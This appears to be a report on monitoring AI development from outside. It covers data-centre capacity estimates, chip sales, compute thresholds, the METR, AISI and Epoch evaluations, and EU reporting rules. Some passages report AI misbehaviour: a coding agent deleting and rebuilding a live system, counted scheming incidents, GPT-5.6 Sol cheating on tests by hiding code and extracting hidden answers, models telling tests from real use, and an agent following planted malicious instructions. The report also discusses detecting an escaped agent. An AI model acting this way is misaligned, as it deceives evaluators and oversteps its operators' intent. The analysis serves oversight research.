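IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their formula gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The building's cooling water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

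Some estimates are less accurate than this. The product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the formula's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the formula gave between 77 and 118 percent of it, but this is a lenient test because Epoch had adjusted the formula using the same data. More broadly, Epoch estimates an 80 percent chance that a figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site listed at 1,000 MW is probably between about 700 and 1,400 MW.

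Researchers can also misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

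Epoch updates a site's timeline when new images or filings arrive, rather than watching continuously. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when builders clear land or put on a roof, but they are too coarse for counting fans, which takes images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Epoch buys these a few at a time. Other organisations do similar work, but not always in public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, and that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

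### Where the figure of 946 megawatts comes from

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which many sources still call xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the site from February 2025, when workers were clearing land next to an existing building. By September the researchers could count 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. The first group of chips was running in October, less than eight months after the land clearing. By mid-June 2026 Epoch put the site at 946 MW.

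The figure looks precise because it comes mainly from the company, SpaceXAI. Its parent, SpaceX, had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and that document listed groups of chips drawing about 210, 220 and "over 400" megawatts. That makes at least 830 MW of server power. Epoch adds its standard 14 percent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 946 MW. Epoch used the satellite images as a check. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines that power the site could supply about 900 MW.

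An outsider with only the images would have come within about 10 percent, which is encouraging. However, the researchers could check their estimate against the company's figures, and a company that never sells shares to the public files no prospectus to check against.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, above Colossus 2. The gap is much smaller than the usual error in the capacity figures, so the order means little. Epoch AI later raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, compared with the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. This made Colossus 2 the largest again. At that point the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

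The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from early November 2026, with users taken from data it published in June. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Known users |
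|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | None listed |

A megawatt in Abilene supports about two and a half times as much computing as one in Horinger, so estimating a site's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it uses. Epoch often has to infer the chips from what the owner was buying at the time.

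### A site in Inner Mongolia

The Horinger site, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Huawei, is a better test of what outsiders can learn without a company's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) relies on seven high-resolution satellite images and on Chinese reports and announcements. The researchers took coloured streaks on a building's cooling fans as a sign that the building was operating. The streaks appear because the satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, while the fan is turning. The researchers also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for cars parked in front.

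In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible. By 12 May its fans were turning, so its start date is known only to within about two months. Epoch reduced its estimate of the number of chips because about 76 percent of the equipment racks were reportedly occupied, which cannot be checked from images.

Identification is also harder than detection here. Many data centres store files or run websites, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish these from AI sites. Cooling equipment can partly solve this problem. At the Horinger campus, the researchers counted only the west and south zones, because these have the heavy cooling that AI chips need and the north zone does not. This method works for buildings full of the newest chips, but less well for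 a modest number of AI chips in an ordinary data centre.

### Permits and power connections

American developers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Developers often install enough generators to carry the whole site, so the application provides a second estimate of the site's power. They do this less and less at the largest AI sites, so researchers have to compare the permit with other evidence. For the Abilene site, they had six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and they settled on 147 MW.

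Permits can show a project before there is anything to photograph, but they record plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, do not publish permits.

Power lines are harder to hide. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that public satellite images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters, which need comparable power. According to the paper, probably no large data centre now runs on buried lines. But a site can also generate its own power. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, and grid records would not have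 shown them.

All these methods measure how much power a site could use, but average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Thermal images might show whether a site is busy, because chips that run day and night keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures, but the images would not show what the chips are doing.

### Chips and company accounts

Chip sales figures give a worldwide total for AI computing capacity without anyone having to locate data centres. Epoch also keeps a database of AI chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because manufacturers often do not publish exact numbers. According to the summary *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent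 interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Over two years, that interval implies between 7-fold and 17-fold growth.

Epoch compared the capacity of the sites in its database with chip sales and estimated on 3 December 2026 that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The site and sales figures are both estimates, so the 90 percent interval runs from 30 to 79 percent. Coverage has risen quickly from the roughly 15 percent cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW, and many smaller sites can together account for a lot of capacity.

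Financial reports usually appear every quarter, and Epoch assumes another quarter between the sale of a chip and its use. Sales records could show more about who owns the chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement* would require manufacturers and distributors to hand over several years of these records, on the reasoning that even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment as a source.

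Export records are similarly limited because they can show that chips were shipped to a country, but not what happened to them there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers. It expresses hope that officials have a better estimate that they have not made public.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, but that the search becomes intractable as the size threshold falls. A site of that size would need about 21 MW at Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, and only 8.5 MW at Colossus 2's. The paper also cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so the site would resemble hundreds of others.

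Better chips will make this kind of monitoring harder. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These trends imply that computing per megawatt at the record sites doubles about every two years. A site built two years later would therefore need about half as much power, and half as much visible cooling, for the same computing capacity.

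### Job advertisements, leaks and user reports

Companies also reveal information in what they write. Job advertisements and professional networking sites show whether a developer is adding or losing safety staff. In March 2026 outsiders learned of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, weeks before its announcement, because the company had left documents about it in an unsecured data store. Technical publications sometimes give a model's training compute or enough detail to estimate it. None of this information arrives on a schedule, and a company can stop publishing, so it is impossible to state the error in estimates based on these sources.

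*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of information that anyone can obtain without covert collection, could reveal an AI system operating outside human control. It considers an AI agent that escapes and acquires its own resources, and a system installed by an organisation that goes beyond what its operators intended. It gives a small example of the second from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage.

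The team reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They then listed 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility and value. The ratings are informed opinion, because nobody has confirmed a real case of lost control on which to test the list.

Conversations that users post online are the trace with the most evidence behind them. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined more than 183,000 shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming, meaning that an AI system pursued a goal while deceiving or evading its users. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. The incidents provide information about deployed systems, but people choose what to post, and more people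 were using AI agents by March. The rise may therefore reflect increased use as much as changes in AI behaviour.

Bollinger and colleagues also favour watching network traffic to the few providers that run frontier models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to send its requests to one of them. One interviewee called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But they also note that ordinary software developers send the same kind of traffic all day, and another interviewee, a security engineer, said of years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Usually only a network operator or the provider can see the traffic, so the claim that this method needs no privileged access looks optimistic.

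The most useful records, the logs that companies keep of requests to their models and of each step an agent takes, were out of reach. Agents inside a company's own cloud system are almost invisible from outside, and agents that run entirely on private hardware leave almost no trace. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can supplement other kinds of monitoring but cannot detect a loss of control in real time. They still think an independent monitoring body is worth starting now, at a cost of about $50 million over its first two to three years, a little over a third of the CTBTO's annual budget.

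### From capacity to capability

Even perfect estimates of buildings and chips would not show what the chips were for. A site can train a new model, answer requests from millions of users or run thousands of small experiments, and its cooling fans look much the same in each case.

The company that owns a site may not be the one using it. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX has since agreed to buy. measuredai reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that Cursor partly trained one of its models there. In June 2026 Google, another competitor, agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from the owner of Colossus 2 for $920 million a month. Outsiders know about these arrangements because someone announced or reported them. Epoch's June data listed no user for a site under construction at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which was due to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents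 in late 2027, three times the size of Colossus 2.

Training compute tracks capability more closely than megawatts do, but it is also an imperfect guide. datacenters-builtforai.pages.dev's *Power & grid demand* reproduces Epoch's estimates for the largest training runs. By these estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5, a more capable model released about six months later, took about 6 × 10²⁵, less than a sixth as much. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have missed GPT-5 while catching the weaker model. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has no model among the eight largest runs listed, probably because outsiders have too little information to estimate its training compute.

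Part of the explanation is that developers now get more out of computing done after the main training run, and out of letting a model work longer on each question. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that running models would take about two-thirds of all AI computing by 2026, up from a third in 2023. Someone who counts only training compute misses this.

### What a 10²⁶ FLOP line catches after two years

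Some laws use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which developers have duties. A fixed threshold becomes less reliable as methods and data improve, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Nobody can measure the rate exactly, but a 3-fold annual fall would become 9-fold after two years, and a 6-fold annual fall would become 36-fold.

An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. If training reaches a third of that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.75 million chip-days. The table shows what a developer needs to match the capability that 10²⁶ FLOP gave at the start. The power figures use Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity.

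| | At the start | After two years, 3-fold a year | After two years, 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the same capability | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days | 19,500 | 2,200 | 540 |
| IT power | 17 MW | 1.8 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Time on all of Colossus 2 | 38 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |

After two years, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, so a 10²⁶ threshold no longer catches models weaker than that. Satellite images do not help either, because a site of 2 MW or less is far smaller than anything outsiders can search for.

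Cold War seismologists had a related problem, because the same seismic magnitude corresponded to different yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan. But the rock at each site didn't change, so they could keep using a formula once they had the right one. The relation between compute and AI capability shifts every year, so anyone who relies on it has to keep remeasuring it.

Compute is still worth monitoring as costs fall, because falling costs also help whoever has the largest sites, so the developers with the most computing power are still likely to have the best models. A compute threshold meant to single out those developers has to rise over time, since Colossus 2 could already do a 10²⁶ run in under two days. Catching every model with a particular dangerous skill would instead mean lowering the threshold, and within a few years it would cover a great many ordinary companies and universities.

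Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which would make each site smaller and less conspicuous. The run would be slower and more expensive, because its chips have to exchange results constantly and links between distant sites are slower than those within a building. The total number of chips sold worldwide would not change, so sales records would be more useful than images for finding a developer who did this.

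Copying is harder to deal with. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. The small model's training run then makes it look less capable than it is, because most of the computing was done earlier, perhaps at another company. The second developer's chip records and power supply would not reveal this.

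### A list of who could build one

Monitoring from outside is best at identifying who could train a frontier model. Only a few companies own sites of several hundred megawatts, and another company would find it hard to build one unnoticed, at least in the United States. Outside observers also get some warning, which the filters over the Pacific could not provide in 1949. The largest sites take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, and Epoch already lists a projected 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Wisconsin site in 2028.

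The list is less reliable for tenants, who may rent enough chips for a frontier run under an unannounced contract. It is least reliable for models a year or two behind the frontier, because smaller sites can train comparable ones. Even for a company at the top of the list, the images and accounts do not show whether it has finished a new model, or whether that model is much better than the one on sale. To learn that, someone has to be able to use the model.

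## Repeated testing of AI models by outside evaluators

In a capability evaluation, testers give each model the same tasks and score it by the same rules so they can compare one model with the next. This is AI monitoring's closest equivalent to a seismometer, but the evaluator needs access to the model and has to run it a thousand times or more.

Three organisations outside the AI companies have tested models repeatedly for long enough to plot a trend: METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California; the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and Epoch AI, which also runs the data-centre database. A US government testing centre has also published results on Chinese models.

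### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

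METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR starts with a suite of tasks that a computer can score, currently 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear test of success.

METR then pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, using the same instructions as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempt times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

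A model by itself only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Staff try the model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as reading the answer from a file the model was not meant to open.

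The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve based on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a 4-hour task, 50 percent on a 16-hour task and 20 percent on a 64-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 4 hours.

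The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the task, so a task rated at two hours on METR's scale may take someone who already knows the project much less time.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

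METR can test a publicly available model without the company's permission. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and the staff trust the result. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR lacks the capacity to test every release. In August 2026, it still had not published estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### The UK institute's cyber tests

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, an average of more than one a month, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and how well they complete tasks on their own. The tested models include open-source ones, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

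AISI applies the time-horizon method to cyberattacks, using tasks in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) per task.

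In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model keeps that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Doubling every eight months means 2.8-fold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth, so anyone planning defences on the November estimate would have greatly underestimated a year's growth. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, later did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-off jump.

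The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps of a 32-step range, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

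A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But going from no completions to three on the second range suggests real improvement. This happened without a new product name, so even an evaluator who tests every named release can miss a change.

### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one number. Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself and collects other scores that companies and researchers publish. It needs no permission to do this and can add a model as soon as enough scores exist.

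The statistical method comes from school testing, where examiners also have to compare people who sat different papers. Each model gets one ability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected result is

benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(–slope × (ability – difficulty)))

Epoch estimates the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. It can compare two models that have not taken the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take. These links are thin over long periods, because old models score close to zero on new benchmarks and new models score close to full marks on old ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* names the shortage of benchmarks that span enough models as the main limit on its analysis of trends.

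The units are set by convention, as they are for IQ. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that going from 115 to 130 on such a scale is not really the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. By that rule, 17 points in 13 months is 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months, which is close to the recent estimates from METR and AISI.

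This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule of thumb comes from METR's own sample of models, so the conversion is partly circular. The forum post adds that people choose and write benchmarks in response to what current models can do, which could distort the index and the time horizons in the same way. Epoch also notes that progress since 2024 has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models directly on such problems, and progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

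### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent, only if the model fails some of the long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed too few of them for a precise estimate. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the interval is too wide to establish whether progress had sped up. METR staff, including David Rein, warned on Twitter that the figure was very uncertain.

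In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, because just 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Seismologists call the same problem clipping. When the ground moves further than an instrument can record, the trace shows that the shaking was strong but not how strong.

The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current suite in January with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

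The same models also reached the limit of what AISI's cyber tasks can measure. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its token limit. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit makes results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

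In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reported three figures for the model's time horizon, and their size depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

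| How METR counts the cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's usual rule is sensible, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. But it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

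METR called none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but a monitoring network could not use the trend as evidence that a model is following it, because the network's purpose would be to detect models that depart from the trend.

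METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

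METR also tested the models' judgment in the update. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because models do poorly on such tasks, evaluators can use them to measure progress for some time yet. The tasks are slower to mark, though, since a person has to read each answer, and two people may disagree about it.

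### How far a model moves between tests

A primary seismic station sends data all the time. An evaluation gives one reading of one model, and until the next reading outsiders can only guess how far the developer has got. Suppose that horizons double every four months and that evaluators test a company's models every six months. Then

growth between readings = 2^(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

A line of models with a time horizon of 10 hours in January will have one of about 28 hours in July. The table shows the growth over other intervals for METR's original doubling time of seven months and the most recent one of 3.6 months.

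| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold |

The last row explains why the International AI Safety Report began in 2025 to issue updates between its annual editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites a study in which the 50 percent horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August of that year.

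METR's record is better than this on average but much worse in places. It added models to its chart on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, never more than 72 days apart. It then added nothing before mid-August, and the longer tasks did not arrive until November. The gaps are longer for some developers. METR measured SpaceXAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no figure for any later Grok model by August 2026. If the Grok line followed the general trend, its time horizon would have grown more than eightfold in that time.

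There is further delay before and after each test. GPT-5.2 was about two months old when it first appeared on the chart in February 2026. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so even a test on release day may come months after the capability first existed.

Testing more often helps only if the measurements are precise enough. The top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 13 times the bottom, while time horizons grow by only about a fifth in a month, so monthly tests would mostly record noise. However, much of the error is common to all the models, because they attempt the same tasks and METR judges them against the same human completion times. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the estimate for any one model.

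*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much METR's results depend on the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

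METR's series is better for measuring the rate of progress than for establishing when a model reaches a particular level, such as a month of work. The rate could also be biased if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. The author could not check this without data that METR has not released.

### Readings that are too low or too high

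Under-elicitation means that evaluators underestimate what a model can do because they use a poor scaffold, unclear instructions or too small a budget. On AISI's 32-step range, models completed more steps when given more tokens, up to 100 million, and the institute thinks they would have kept improving beyond that. A criminal group or a government with money to spend could therefore get more out of a model than its published horizon suggests.

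Benchmark contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, inflates scores because the model can answer from memory. METR keeps its tasks private for this reason. When it tests a model through another company's servers, it looks for a company that will not store the data. Epoch's index is more vulnerable because it draws partly on public benchmarks, although a single contaminated benchmark has less effect when there are many others.

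Automatic scoring also overstates models' abilities. METR staff examined code that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Naam argues that the problem is much larger. He calculates that AI agents inside OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, roughly a thirty-third of the horizon that benchmarks imply. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI's tasks are rated by how long they take its own researchers and METR's by how long they take newcomers, which can make up to a tenfold difference. The rest is probably real, because a company's daily work is messier than a test. But OpenAI's own figures are also rising quickly. Its *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success on tasks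 of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability.

### Who can test which models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. Evaluators can test these open-weight models without asking permission, for as long as they like, and others can repeat the tests on exactly the same model.

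METR did 12 of the 15 capability evaluations in its *Featured Research* in partnership with the developer. The other three, which METR lists as having no company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's AI group), Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It had downloaded their openly available weights and run them on its own servers. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models performed worse, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks.

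The centre also reported that an AI agent running on DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its task. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance, and the Commerce Department has an interest in that conclusion because it promotes American technology. Other researchers can check at least part of the work, because DeepSeek's weights are public. This is a little like the IMS, whose member states can all repeat the analysis from the raw data.

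Nothing comparable exists for models that companies keep to themselves. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited working notes. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview before its release, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In the autumn, METR saw test scores for three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any the public could use, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access in such cases depends on company policy.

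The models that outside evaluators can test most freely are usually some way behind the frontier, and evaluators cannot test an unannounced model until its developer decides to share it.

### What continuous testing would take

If these programmes ran continuously, they would need a steady supply of new tasks. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer ones. Suppose the best models' horizon is 40 hours, a working week, and evaluators want 30 tasks of 160 hours each to find where the models start to fail. If three people have to complete each task to time it, that alone takes 14,400 hours, or about seven years of one person's work.

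If horizons doubled every four months, tasks with the same margin would be eight times as long a year later. Timing people on them would take 58 person-years. Each attempt would last more than seven months, and the horizon would more than triple in that time, so the tasks would be out of date before anyone finished timing them. Evaluators will therefore have to rely more on estimates of how long tasks take, as METR and AISI already do for many of their tasks, or find a measure that does not depend on human time.

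Continuous testing would also need standing access, including to model versions that companies use only internally. If evaluators tested the latest model of four developers once a month, and each test took METR's usual one to two weeks, they would need at least one or two teams that did nothing else. Evaluators would also have to choose the test dates themselves, because a developer that decides when to invite them can pick a time before its best model is ready.

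The cost of running the models would depend on how thoroughly the evaluators tried to bring out their abilities. A thousand runs at the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on its ranges would use 100 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is $500,000 per evaluation, or $24 million a year for four developers tested monthly. This is about a sixth of the CTBTO's annual budget, not counting salaries or the cost of new tasks. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives access and tokens from the companies. At this scale, it would need either much larger gifts from the companies it tests or a funder willing to pay for tests even when they find nothing unusual.

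## Reporting duties and evaluators inside AI companies

Before a company releases a model, its staff know how capable it is, what work they have given it, and whether it has done anything it was not meant to do. They can also judge how much of the research on the next model it is doing, which affects how soon the next one will arrive. Outsiders cannot learn these things from public benchmarks or satellite images.

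Governments can require companies to report this information. They can also rely on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with standing access inside the company. Both arrangements are new. The European Union could not enforce its reporting rules until August 2026, and the first embedded evaluators started work that autumn.

### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after they learn that it will. Developers usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so the Commission could receive the notice before the model is finished.

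Developers can meet most of their other duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, before they put a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model, the company's assessment of its risks and the safeguards.

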